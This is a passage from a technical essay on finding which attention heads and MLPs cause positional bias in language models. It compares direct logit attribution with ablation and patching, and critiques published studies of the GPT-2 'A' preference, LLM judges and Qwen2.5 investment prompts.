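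GPT-2 Medium does have a positional bias on the colour task. Merullo and colleagues note in an appendix that its answers depended on the order of the objects, but they don't trace this to particular heads. Their attention-blocking experiment, which left the model guessing, suggests that the copying heads are involved. With the question blocked, these heads attended less to the right colour if it was listed first or third, but not if it was second. They may therefore favour the middle option without better information. The same heads copy names in the other task, so a ranking by position part could list them for both tasks without identifying anything specific to the bias.

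Li and Subramani tested this kind of specificity by removing whole circuits. With the method that gave an overlap of 0.56, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of these were MLPs. The other three were heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. It's best to count heads and MLPs separately, because a model has few MLPs and the same ones can appear in every circuit and inflate the overlaps.

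Single heads can be just as unspecific. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), the most important head for a maths task in a Qwen model raised the logits of answers. Removing it reduced exact matches by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic prompts, but by as much as 10.0 on control prompts. Researchers should therefore also measure the content part when they test transfer between categories. If the positional and content parts shrink by the same proportion, the removed heads probably weaken every preference, not only the positional one.

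### When overlap and transfer disagree

Two lists of components can differ a lot even when the components on them are interchangeable. Makou and colleagues examined connections that appeared in the circuit for only one band of word frequency. When they added these connections to a core shared by all the bands, copying improved 81% to 97% as much for words from other bands as for words from the connections' own band. The circuits therefore differed mostly in which of the redundant connections they included.

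Rai and colleagues got less reassuring results when they varied the wording, complexity or subject of four tasks and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Both circuits transferred in 43 of 136 pairs, only one transferred in 86, and neither did in 7. The median overlap was 0.54 when both transferred and 0.55 when only one did, so overlap couldn't distinguish these outcomes. These results are a good reason to test transfer in both directions.

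In one of their comparisons, Qwen2.5-7B read a list of objects in boxes and had to name the contents of one box. The circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The overlap between circuits also fell with distance, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth. In a long list, the components that favour the first slot may well differ from those that favour the last, and two-option prompts can't reveal this.

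The same head can act on different information in different prompts. Franco and colleagues traced what made each head attend where it did in the Mary and John task, and found that the task used common heads across four languages, but the signals that directed their attention were often specific to one language. In our example, earlier components might direct head A to the first stock using the order of the names, and to the first applicant using the letter in front of that applicant. Head A would look the same in both categories, but a correction to the earlier components might work in only one.

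### Comparing models of different sizes

Heads can't be matched between models by number. Heads in the same layer add their outputs together, so we could renumber them, along with their weights, without changing what the model does. There is therefore no reason to expect separately trained models to have similar heads in the same place. Models also differ in their numbers of layers and heads, and the larger model doesn't always have more. Pythia-1B has 16 layers of 8 heads, while the smaller Pythia-410M has 24 layers of 16 heads. A claim that head 5 in layer 20 causes the bias in two models would be meaningless without evidence that the two heads are alike.

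We can compare bias heads across model sizes by relative depth, which is a head's layer divided by the number of layers. If the bias heads of two models are both spread over the second half of the network, the match is weak evidence that the models share components, because that range contains half of all the heads and late heads usually have the largest direct effects anyway. A match is stronger evidence if the bias heads fall in a narrow band and the heads with large content parts are elsewhere.

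We can also compare how concentrated the bias is by counting how many heads make up half the position part. In the stock example, head A is enough. In real models, some heads favour the first slot and others the second, so their contributions can largely cancel, and a single head can exceed the sum. It's safer to add up the two directions separately and count the heads needed for half of the larger total. We should also report the count as a percentage of all heads, because ten heads are 7% of the heads in GPT-2 Small but only 0.2% of those in Llama 3.1 70B.

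Larger models tend to spread a function over more components. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that larger Pythia models needed more components for the same tasks, while the algorithm for the Mary and John task stayed much the same. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), removing heads affected results on a test with ambiguous words about 30 times as much in Pythia-14M as in Pythia-410M, which has 16 times as many heads. The larger model may have had other heads that could do the same work.

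This also affects comparisons between prompts. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten most important heads for the name and colour tasks in larger versions of GPT-2. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large but none in GPT-2 XL. Yet at least five of the heads from XL's name task played the same role in the colour task, four by copying the word they attended to and one by suppressing it. So a large model can handle two tasks in a similar way even when the lists of most important heads overlap little.

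It is therefore most informative to compare models of different sizes by what their components do. *Weight Patching* (2026) located the heads that mattered most for following instructions in three Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. These heads attended to the instruction much more than random heads did, and more than the same heads did in versions of the models without instruction training.

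We could measure how much each model's top heads attend to the first-listed option in both option orders, and whether they raise or lower the logit of the option they attend to. We could compare them with random heads from the same layers and with the heads that have the largest content parts. If a head in each of two models attends to the first option in both orders and raises its logit, the heads share a behavior relevant to the bias, regardless of where they are in their models.

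### The preference for "A" in four sizes of GPT-2

In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) looked for the source of a strong preference for the answer A in GPT-2 Small, Medium, Large and XL. They used five sets of multiple-choice questions with two to five options, and A was never correct in the test questions. The rate of A answers did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Large chose A on at least 97.6% of questions in every set, but XL's rate ranged from 17% to 98% across the sets. Small chose A on 45.5% of the two-option questions, no more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

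An MLP's output is a sum of vectors, one for each neuron, and the neuron's activity determines how strongly each vector counts. Li and Gao looked for vectors and attention heads that favoured A over the correct letter:

| Model | Layers | A answers | MLP vectors (layer: neuron) | Main heads (layer.head) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12 | 32–63% | 9: 1853, 2859, 788 | 8.1, 10.8 |
| Medium | 24 | 82–97% | 20: 3713, 1731 | 18.12, 20.5 |
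| Large | 36 | 98–100% | 34: 1541, 2103, 4178 | 23.8, 30.0 |
| XL | 48 | 17–98% | 37: 423, 2966; 38: 4191, 4174; 44: 4967, 2995, 128 | 31.9, 34.14 |

Layers and heads are numbered from 0. All the vectors are in the last quarter of the network, and the heads begin about two thirds of the way through. This is a narrower match than "the second half", but we can't tell whether it is specific to the bias without a similar list of components that favour the correct answer. In the last one or two layers, the MLPs favoured the correct letter, but not strongly enough to reverse the preference.

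Two features of the method make the list less certain. Li and Gao's formula, as written, normalises each component's output by its own size rather than by the scale of the whole stream. They also analysed only questions the model answered with A, so the list may include amplifiers as well as components with a fixed preference for A.

To edit a vector, they subtracted the unembedding direction of A and added eight times the direction of the correct letter. Editing one vector brought Small to 100% accuracy on all five sets. Editing the best vectors in Large and XL gave 91% to 100% accuracy on held-out questions, while editing Medium's best gave 27.5% to 98.1%. The edited models lost some ability elsewhere, averaging 79% to 91% accuracy on the original Mary and John task.

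These accuracies are much less impressive than they look. The correct letter differs from question to question, so the edit apparently gives the model the answer. That would explain how GPT-2 Small could answer every question in ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. When Li and Gao added only twice the direction of the correct letter, accuracy on ARC was 1.3% for the main vector in Small and 37.5% for the one in Large. So the high scores depended on adding the answer and not just on subtracting A. The scores show that these vectors can change the output, but not that the vectors caused the original preference.

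The heads had less consistent effects. Li and Gao swapped each head's attention to A with its attention to the correct letter. For head 18.12 in Medium, this gave 90.7% accuracy on the two-option evaluation questions but only 1.3% on the five-option ones. The swaps had almost no effect in Small and Large, and only small effects on some sets in XL. All four models tend to answer A, but these results don't establish that the same mechanism causes this in each model.

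It's also unclear whether the models prefer the first slot. The first option was always labelled A, so the experiment can't distinguish a preference for the slot from a preference for the letter. The models might also favour "A" because it's a common word at the start of a sentence. Li and Gao listed the tokens whose logits each vector raised most. In Small, the main vectors raised the logits of "The", "This" and "In" as well as "A", so they may just help to begin a sentence. The main vector in Large raised those of "A" and "An". One vector in Medium raised those of "first", "1" and "begin", which looks more like a preference for a slot, but it met the criteria for a bias vector only 38.2% of the time.

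When Li and Gao replaced the words in the questions with random characters or random words, the models still chose A 65% to 100% of the time. This suggests that the preference doesn't depend much on content, but it could still come from either the letter or its position in the list.

Evidence from other models is mixed. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found that removing the option letters notably reduced the bias, while shuffling them made little difference, and concluded that a preference for certain letters was a main cause. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) found the shuffling test inconclusive because its results varied so much between models. When rare symbols replaced the letters, models still preferred some symbols, and shuffling the symbols changed the bias unpredictably. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* tested newer models on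 legal questions and found that the slot mattered more than the letter.

The answer for GPT-2 could differ from all of these, and it could vary between the model's four sizes. Swapping the labels separately from the options would determine the answer for each vector.

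## Checking an attribution by intervention

A head's share can be computed correctly and still be misleading about what causes a bias. The share measures only the head's direct contribution to the answer in one run of the model. It leaves out the head's effect on later components and can't show what those components would do without the head. To test whether the head causes the bias, researchers change its output while the model runs and check whether the bias changes.

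McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish the direct effect of replacing a component's output, which its share estimates, from two others:

- The *total effect* is the change in the logits when all later components respond to the replacement.
- The *indirect effect* is the change when later components respond, but the component's own contribution to the final sum stays as it was.

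If the normalisation scale is fixed, the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

### Heads that act through other heads

Head A gives the first-listed stock 2.0 logits in both orders because it puts 0.7 of its attention on the first option and 0.2 on the second. Suppose it attends more to the first option because an early head, head E, marks the tokens of whichever stock comes first. Head E adds nothing directly to either name's logit, so its share of the direct attribution is zero.

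Head E has no share, but if we remove it, head A might divide its attention equally, with 0.45 on each stock and 0.1 still on the rest of the prompt. Head A's share would then be 0.45 × 3 − 0.45 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 in both orders. The model's position part would fall from 2.0 to 0.5 while the content part stayed at 1.0, so the model would pick X in both orders and its choice would no longer flip.

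More accurate shares wouldn't reveal head E, because it acts at the tokens of the first stock. Its effect is attributed to head A, which carries the result to the final token position.

*Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports a route like this in Mistral-7B. The model had to look up one entry in a list of 50 key-value pairs, and it did worse when the entry was in the middle. Layers 15 to 20, which attend to the requested entry, also attended to it less when it was in the middle.

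The researchers then changed the causal mask in layers 2 to 8 only, so that the entry's tokens could no longer attend to anything before the entry. With this change, the model should process the entry as if it came first. Attention to the entry in layers 15 to 20 rose, as did accuracy, wherever the entry was in the list. For entries in the middle, attention rose almost to the level for entries at the beginning. The later layers still had their normal mask and position encodings, so the change must have reached them through the residual stream.

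Looking up an entry differs from preferring an option, and Yu and colleagues didn't measure shares. But a model that compares two stocks also has to attend to them, and early layers could affect that attention in the same way.

### Erasure

Direct logit attribution counts everything a component writes, even if a later component removes it. Suppose a head adds 2.0 logits to the first option's lead, and a later head responds to this output by subtracting 1.8. Both attributions are correct, but the earlier head is not a major cause of the bias, because its net effect is only 0.2 logits.

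In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found this kind of erasure in a four-layer transformer. They measured how much of each component's output remained in the residual stream after each later step. Almost all of the output of L0H2, an attention head in the first layer, remained through the second layer. Six of the eight heads in the third layer then wrote in the opposite direction, together removing about 91% of it.

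To check that these heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the heads' inputs but left it in the residual stream. After the third layer's attention, 91% of that output remained, compared with 12% in a normal run.

They then looked for prompts on which L0H2 would seem important. In one, about whether something is on the top or the bottom in a cupboard, the model correctly predicted "bottom", and L0H2 contributed a large share of that word's lead over "top". But its share hardly changed across 300 trials in which they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head contributed towards "bottom" whatever the prompt was about. When they did the same to four other heads with large shares, one for each of their prompts, those shares changed sharply.

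Swapping the order of the options would catch this error if the answers are names, but not if they are letters and the list always runs A then B. It also can't reveal erasure when the erased output does depend on the slot.

It's unclear how much erasure affects attributions in large models, but layers that partly cancel each other are common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output tended to point partly against that of the layer before, with a typical cosine similarity between −0.15 and −0.3 (−1 means exactly opposite). When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction.

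GPT-2 and Phi models did not show the pattern. In the other families it was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, while the heads with the largest shares are usually later. Patrawala and colleagues also compared whole outputs, and only a small part of each output separates two answers. So their results are a good reason to test for erasure, but we can't use them to estimate how much of a late head's share to discount.

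### Self-repair

Later components can also compensate for one that researchers remove. Wang and colleagues noticed this in GPT-2 small, where backup heads copied the name after they disabled the usual heads. They suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They expected the answer's logit to fall by at least the layer's direct contribution, since the replacement might also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less.

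In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLPs, which normally lowered the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If ablating head A caused the same compensation, the position part would fall from 2.0 to 1.4 rather than to zero. Direct contributions closely matched the effects of ablation only in late layers, which have few components after them.

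Multiplying every result by a constant can't correct for self-repair, because the amount of repair varies widely from token to token. Rushing and Nanda found this when they ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text. Sometimes the later components overcompensated and the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relationship to the result of ablation. The neurons that compensated also changed with the prompt. When one head in Pythia-160M was ablated, no neuron was among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

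More recent results also suggest that compensation is substantial. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), removing the components with the largest contributions lowered the answer's logit by only about half as much as those contributions predicted.

Erasure and self-repair can look the same in an ablation experiment, because in both cases the bias shrinks by less than the head's share. We can distinguish them by recomputing every component's share in the ablated run. With erasure, a later component that pushed against the head now pushes less, while with self-repair, a component that pushes the same way as the head now pushes more. The difference matters because an erased head had little net effect on the intact model, while a head with a backup may have had its full effect.

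### What to put in a head's place

*Ablation* deletes a component's output or replaces it with an average. *Activation patching* replaces it with the output from another run, such as the run with the stocks swapped. The table shows the model's position part P and content part C after we replace the output of head A or head B in both orders. We assume that the scale and all other components stay the same, and that a head's average output over many pairs favours neither X nor Y.

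| Replacement | Head A replaced | Head B replaced |
|---|---|---|
| None | P = 2.0, C = 1.0 | P = 2.0, C = 1.0 |
| Zero | P = 0, C = 1.0 | P = 2.0, C = −0.5 |
| Average over many pairs | P = 0, C = 1.0 | P = 2.0, C = −0.5 |
| Output from the swapped run | P = −2.0, C = 1.0 | P = 2.0, C = 1.0 |
| Average of this pair's two runs | P = 0, C = 1.0 | P = 2.0, C = 1.0 |

Patching from the swapped run reverses head A's push. The head favoured Y in the Y-first run, so its patched output favours Y in the X-first run, where Y is in the second slot. Patching doesn't affect head B, which writes the same vector in both runs. Patching is therefore useful for finding components whose output depends on the order, but the position part should change sign rather than disappear. Replacing a head's output with its average over the same pair's two runs removes only the part that depends on the order. This is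 especially useful for a head with both a position part and a content part, because the content part remains.

Patching from the swapped run can fail when the answers are letters. If the list always runs A then B, a head that favours the first slot writes towards A in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. Letting each option keep its letter when it moves solves this. X is then always A, and the Y-first list runs B then A, so each letter identifies an option, as a name would, rather than a slot.

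The same problem affects how we should read the 58% decision depth in *Opening LLM Judges*. For 8 to 12 pairs per judge, the paper patched in the whole residual stream at the final token position from the swapped run, at ten depths. It recorded the earliest depth at which this changed the verdict on most pairs. But if a judge answers A in both orders, there is no reason to expect patching one run with the other to change the letter. The measured depth is therefore better evidence of where judges settle a choice based on content than of where positional bias arises.

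Both patching and ablation are worth using. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by how much their attribution differs between paired conditions, then applies both tests. Patching a head can change the answer even when other components would preserve the original difference if that head were ablated. For positional bias, patching therefore tests whether a head can pass on information about which option came first, and ablation tests whether the model depends on that head to do so.

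Replacing a head's output with zeros is the simplest method, but it distorts the model the most. Later layers were trained on the head's typical output, and a zero vector may never occur on real text. Zeros also tend to lower the normalisation scale. Rushing and Nanda show an extreme case in a last-layer head of Pythia-160M. On some tokens, deleting the head's output raised the correct token's logit, even though the head itself had been raising that logit. No attention head or MLP came after it, so only the normalisation could have caused this. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero-ablation or holding the normalisation scale fixed.

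Measuring the logit difference also helps here. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the answer's logit sometimes rose again as the researchers removed more components, but its lead over other answers fell steadily.

### Running the test

For positional bias, the test could go like this:

1. Choose the heads by their position parts on some of the pairs, and keep the other pairs for the test.
2. Replace each head's output with an average, and patch it from the swapped run as a second test. Replace it at every token position if the head might act at the options' tokens, as head E does.
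3. Run the model again in both orders, and calculate the new position part and content part.
4. Do the same with many sets of random heads from the same layers.
5. Test the heads one at a time, then in groups.
6. Check that the model still picks the better option on easy pairs, and that the answer tokens still have most of the probability.

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) shows why the random sets matter. Alam tested a method for finding heads that cause social bias in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models had to say which of two social groups had some trait, and any answer that chose a group counted as unfair. Ablating each of ten random sets of heads, matched by layer to the selected ones, gave unfairness rates from 64.1% to 100%. With only one random set, the selected heads could have looked much better or much worse than random heads, depending on which set was drawn.

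Broken output can also look like reduced bias. One ablation of Llama 3.1 8B seemed to cut unfairness by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of the ablated model's answers could not be classified. Positional bias could seem to fall for the same reason. If a damaged model no longer distinguished between the options or their slots, its position part would approach zero, but so would its content part, so both need to be measured.

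It also helps to include a test that should succeed. None of the head sets Alam tested reduced unfairness, but a set chosen by reversing the same method reliably stopped the models from refusing to answer, so the experiment could detect an effect. For positional bias, ablating the heads with the largest content parts should lower the model's content part. If it doesn't, failing to lower the position part by ablating other heads means little. One of Alam's early runs failed because the head-masking code had silently stopped working, and the results looked just like a real absence of effect. A quick check that the logits have changed would rule this out.

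Testing groups of components is important because those with the same role can compensate when one is removed. In their study of sign errors, Agarwal and colleagues removed the part of selected layers' outputs that separates a plus from a minus. Removing it from one layer had almost no effect, except in the final layers of Llama 3.3 70B. Removing it from five layers together lowered the wrong sign's lead in that model by 4.25 logits on determinants and 7.09 on calculus, and in Qwen2.5-72B by 2.52 on determinants. All three drops were larger than those from any of 40 random sets of five layers. In Mistral Small and Phi-4, even removing it from five layers had little effect.

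If intervening on single heads doesn't change the bias as expected but intervening on the whole group does, the heads are probably redundant. If intervening on the group doesn't work either, the bias may come from components with small attribution shares, or other components may be compensating for the intervention.

### Attribution and ablation in 41 judge models

The most direct evidence on positional bias comes from *Opening LLM Judges*, by Sourabrata Mukherjee and Sunayana Sitaram of Microsoft Research. They studied models that judge which of two answers is better, and intervened on 41 of them. They ranked each model's components once by direct logit attribution and once by the effect of knocking each one out. The two rankings correlated at only 0.31 on average (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.33), and the correlation was below 0.5 for 95% of the judges. Attribution peaked at layer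 30, while the effect of knocking components out peaked at layer 18.

They attribute the disagreement to indirect effects, which made up 82% of the biased effect they measured. More of the indirect effect passed through later MLPs than through later attention heads. Even a perfectly accurate measurement of direct effects would therefore have captured less than a fifth of the components' biased effect.

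Attribution may have found the most important components even though the correlation is 0.31. Most components in a large model have little effect on any given task, and tiny differences can reorder them. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared a different attribution method with activation patching on 1,024 heads and found a correlation of 0.39. About 900 of those heads had a negligible causal effect, which the paper says explains much of the disagreement. For a researcher choosing heads to test, it would be more useful to know how many of the top twenty by attribution are also in the top twenty by ablation.

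The gap between layers 30 and 18 is harder to explain by noise among unimportant heads. We would also expect this gap if middle layers form a preference and late layers turn it into an answer. But the judges have different numbers of layers, so relative depths would be easier to interpret than layer numbers.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also ablated the heads that ranked highest for positional bias. This reduced the gap caused by answer order by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Ablating heads selected on one benchmark reduced the gap by 51% on other benchmarks. This is good evidence that in many judges a small set of heads accounts for much of the bias, and that the set is not specific to one benchmark.

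The paper never states how it ranked the heads. It lists "per-head knockout" among its interventions and direct logit attribution in a separate group of measures computed from stored activations, so the ranking probably came from knocking out each head and measuring the effect on the bias. The result is therefore not good evidence that direct logit attribution can find those heads.

If so, the 33% to 54% is partly a result of choosing heads by the same measure used to judge them. The 51% on other benchmarks is more convincing because those questions weren't used to choose the heads. We would still need to measure how much of the bias disappears when the heads are chosen by their position parts instead. The ablations also left about half of the gap or more, which other sources of bias or self-repair could explain.

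### Finding a decision without being able to change it

Agarwal and colleagues show that a successful attribution doesn't guarantee a successful intervention. In their five models, the wrong sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70% to 100% of errors, depending on the model and task. Direct logit attribution traced this lead to a few late MLP layers in most models. The researchers used one batch of solutions to choose the layers and a direction separating plus from minus, and they recorded their predictions before scoring a second batch.

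They then subtracted that direction from the residual stream at the chosen layers. This flipped between 4% and 93% of the second-batch errors in which the model had wrongly written a minus, depending on the model and task. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest rate, on calculus, but that was only 13 of 14 errors. Phi-4 had the lowest rates, about 4% on both tasks, even though 97% and 100% of its errors peaked late. The effects were specific to the direction, since subtracting a random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 cases across both batches.

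Intervening had little effect on Phi-4, partly because its preferences were so strong. On determinants, the wrong sign had a median lead of 17.8 logits, and about 15 late layers contributed to it. Replacing the output of each of the 15 top-contributing MLPs with its average lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a layer's effect is easier to remove if it is a fixed push towards minus than if it amplifies an earlier decision, but their results don't support this well. Llama, whose last layer is their clearest amplifier, had the highest rate of flips, and Qwen2.5-72B, their clearest case of a fixed push, was in the middle.

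The intervention also broke correct answers. In Llama, it flipped 95% of the correct minus signs on determinants but none of the correct plus signs. So the direction represented "minus" rather than "mistake", and subtracting it removed minus signs whether or not they were correct.

Something similar could happen with positional bias. The correct letter heads in Chinchilla appear to select an option partly by its place in the list, so a direction that represents "the first option" may carry both a bias towards that position and a justified choice of the option there. Removing the whole direction would then disrupt justified choices as well as reduce the bias, which is another reason to measure the content part after every intervention.

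However, positional bias may be easier to change than a sign in Phi-4. It matters most when the model is nearly indifferent, so an intervention needs to move the logit difference by only one or two logits rather than seventeen. Redundancy could still prevent this, since backup components can preserve a small preference as well as a large one.

Attention also plays a different role in the two problems. For sign errors, removing any one of the candidate heads changed the sign's lead by at most 0.46 logits, and the MLPs contributed most of that lead. I expect ablating heads to have a larger effect on positional bias, because the bias depends on heads to carry the order of the options to the final token position, even if MLPs then amplify it.

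### Why attribution is still a good place to start

Ablation takes much more compute than attribution. For the 306 ordered pairs of 18 companies, attribution needs 306 runs to give every head's share. Ablating each of the 5,120 heads in Llama 3.1 70B separately would take more than 1.5 million runs. Using attribution to choose fifty heads to ablate would reduce this to about 15,000.

Direct logit attribution measures direct effects in the model as it normally runs, and is exact apart from normalisation. Ablation measures a damaged model, in which an important head can look irrelevant if a backup takes over. McGrath and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious then whether the component that contributed in the intact model or the one that would have replaced it is responsible for the answer. Attribution and ablation can disagree without either being wrong, because one measures a component's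 direct contribution and the other measures the effect of removing it.

There is some evidence that attribution works as a filter. In *Through the Looking Glass*, removing the components with the largest contributions changed the model's prediction, while removing the same number of random components didn't. Self-repair is less of a problem for a filter than for an exact measurement. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they should still stand out even if later components partly compensate for their removal.

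Ablating the heads on the list can show that a head with a large share doesn't matter, as with L0H2, but it can't find a head that attribution left off the list, as with head E. If most of the effect is indirect, as in the 41 judges, these omissions could be a more serious problem than the heads listed by mistake.

Every part of the bias eventually appears in some component's share, because nothing else reaches the logits, so we can trace it backwards from the late heads that attribution identifies. To do this, we ablate earlier layers one at a time, replacing each layer's output with its average over both orders, and recompute the late heads' position parts. If head A's position part falls from 2.0 to 0.5 when we ablate the layer containing head E, we need to test only that layer's heads individually. An 80-layer model would need 80 layer ablations, whereas testing every head would take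 5,120.

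## A published case: financial choices in three sizes of Qwen2.5

Dimino and colleagues, four researchers at the AI company Domyn, argue that the same few layers and attention heads cause positional bias regardless of the prompt's topic or the model's size. They posted their study in August 2025 and presented it that November at ICAIF, a conference on AI in finance. It covers three open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The behavioural results mostly hold up. The internal analysis shows that some heads matter repeatedly for these prompts, but not that they cause the bias.

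### The prompts and the two statistics

The prompts covered 18 large American technology and media companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. Each prompt named two of them by stock ticker and asked which was the better investment on one of ten criteria, such as growth, risk or dividends. Template 1 puts the companies first ("Between X and Y, which is the better investment based on growth?"). Template 2 puts the criterion first ("Based on growth, which is the better investment: X or Y?"). A system message told the model to act as a conservative, moderate or aggressive investment adviser, or gave it no particular style (the Default).

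The 306 ordered pairs, ten criteria, two templates and four styles combine to give 24,480 different prompts. Dimino and colleagues ran each one three times, for 73,440 observations. The repeats add little information, because the logits are the same on every run apart from rounding.

They compared only the logits of the two tickers, so the two probabilities always add up to 100%. The *shift* for a company is its probability when it comes first minus its probability when it comes second. For the invented stocks X and Y, X gets 95% in the first slot and 27% in the second, a shift of 68 percentage points. Y goes from 73% to 5%, which is also 68 points. The two companies in a pair always have equal shifts, so the 306 ordered pairs give only 153 distinct values. The shift also gives the average preference for the first-listed company, which is halfway between the shift and 100%, or 84% in this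 example.

The study summarises the shifts for each criterion with the *Hodges–Lehmann estimate*, which is the median of the averages of every possible pair of shifts, including each shift paired with itself. For shifts of 0, 10 and 80 points, the averages are 0, 5, 10, 40, 45 and 80, so the estimate is 25. The mean would be 30 and the median 10. A few extreme shifts affect the estimate less than they would affect a mean.

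The other statistic is an effect size called *r*, which comes from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the shifts by size, ignoring their signs, and checks whether the positive ones hold more of the high ranks than chance would give them. The result is a standardised score Z, and

r = Z / √N

where N is the number of shifts that aren't zero. If all N shifts have the same sign, Z is as large as it can be, and r is the square root of 1.5(N + 1)/(2N + 1), or about 0.87 for any large N. So an r of 0.87 means that every pair shifted in the same direction, even if each shifted by only a hundredth of a point. It measures how consistent the bias is, and the size has to come from the Hodges–Lehmann estimate.

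### How the three models chose

The table gives the Hodges–Lehmann shift in percentage points, all in the Default style. Positive numbers favour the first slot.

| Criterion | 1.5B, template 1 | 7B, template 1 | 14B, template 1 | 14B, template 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESG (environmental, social and governance record) | 76.5 | 49.3 | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| Sentiment | 82.7 | 35.2 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Technical indicators | 82.7 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
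| Fundamentals | 81.4 | 82.7 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Growth | 74.6 | 36.5 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Innovation | 64.9 | 23.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Risk | 62.1 | 31.9 | 28.1 | 6.3 |
| Dividends | 68.1 | 59.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sector leadership | 75.2 | 46.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Generic | 72.5 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two smaller models have a strong primacy bias on every criterion. In the 1.5B model r is 0.86 or 0.87 throughout, which is its ceiling, so practically every pair of companies shifted towards the first slot. In the 7B model it is between 0.82 and 0.87. This is about as clear as a behavioural result can be. (The 1.5B figures for Sentiment and Technical indicators agree to the decimal, including both ends of their confidence intervals. That looks like a copying error, but one wrong row wouldn't change the picture.)

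The 14B model shows almost no shift on most criteria, although the shift for Risk is still 28.1 points. The shift generally falls as model size increases, which agrees with what Li and colleagues found on exam questions. However, the shift for Fundamentals did not fall between the 1.5B and 7B models.

The zeros need care for two reasons. First, a Hodges–Lehmann estimate of 0.0 doesn't require every pair to have a shift of zero. If 71% of the pairs have no shift, just over half of the averages of two shifts are zero, and so is their median. The other 29% of pairs could all have large shifts.

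The second reason is that a position bias barely changes the probabilities when the content part is large. Suppose the position part stays at 2.0 logits, as for stocks X and Y, but the content part grows from 1.0 to 6.0. X then gets 99.97% in the first slot and 98.2% in the second, so the shift drops from 68 points to 1.8 even though the position part hasn't changed. The 14B model may be less biased than the smaller ones, or its content part may be larger. Dimino and colleagues had the logits that would distinguish these possibilities, but report only probabilities.

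The adviser style also has a large effect at 14B. The shift for Growth was 0.0 in the Default style but −48.8 points in the Conservative style, where the second-listed company got about 74% of the probability on average. A single model can therefore favour the first slot on Risk and the second on Growth, depending on the system message.

Some of the study's interpretations of these results rely too much on r. It describes Growth and Innovation as especially sensitive to the template because r rises from 0.53 to 0.75 for Growth and from 0.17 to 0.72 for Innovation, but the shifts changed by only 0.2 and 0.1 points. It calls Fundamentals and Risk relatively consistent, although their shifts fell from 7.9 to 1.6 and from 28.1 to 6.3. The drop for Risk is uncertain, since the confidence interval under template 2 runs from 0.9 to 34.0. The study also says the Aggressive style nearly eliminates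 the bias for Sector leadership and Innovation, but their shifts were already 0.0 under the Default style.

### What they found inside the models

Dimino and colleagues ran three internal analyses. All three use the first token of each ticker and compare the first-listed company with the second.

In what they call direct logit attribution, they applied the unembedding to the residual stream after every layer and at every token position, and took the difference between the two tickers' logits. In a logit lens analysis, they recorded each ticker's rank among all the tokens in the vocabulary, but only at the final token position. In the third analysis, they set the output of each attention head to zero, one head at a time, and measured how much the logit difference changed when they ran the model again.

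They then combined the results across criteria and templates and kept the layers, token positions and heads with scores above the 90th percentile. They listed the heads that kept recurring as "universal positional bias heads". In the table, layers and heads are numbered from 0, and a head's relative depth is its layer divided by the number of layers.

| | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers × heads per layer | 28 × 12 | 28 × 28 | 48 × 40 |
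| Heads in total | 336 | 784 | 1,920 |
| Layers with the strongest "attribution" | 12–24 | 12–24 | 32–48 |
| Overlap of heads between templates | 39.5% | 45.7% | 41.8% |
| "Universal" heads (layer.head) | 16.0, 17.3, 21.9, 21.11, 22.4 | 0.7, 17.27, 18.9, 18.25, 23.10 | 25.7, 29.12, 30.7, 30.8, 30.20, 30.38, 32.4, 32.30, 32.33, 35.10, 35.30, 36.21, 36.23 |
| Share of all heads | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
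| Average relative depth | 69% | 54% (68% without head 0.7) | 66% |

They conclude from this that middle and late layers are the "universal locus" of positional bias, and that a small set of heads there act as "bias engines". In their account, rewording the prompt changes when the bias enters but not which layers and heads carry it. They recommend targeting these heads to remove the bias in general.

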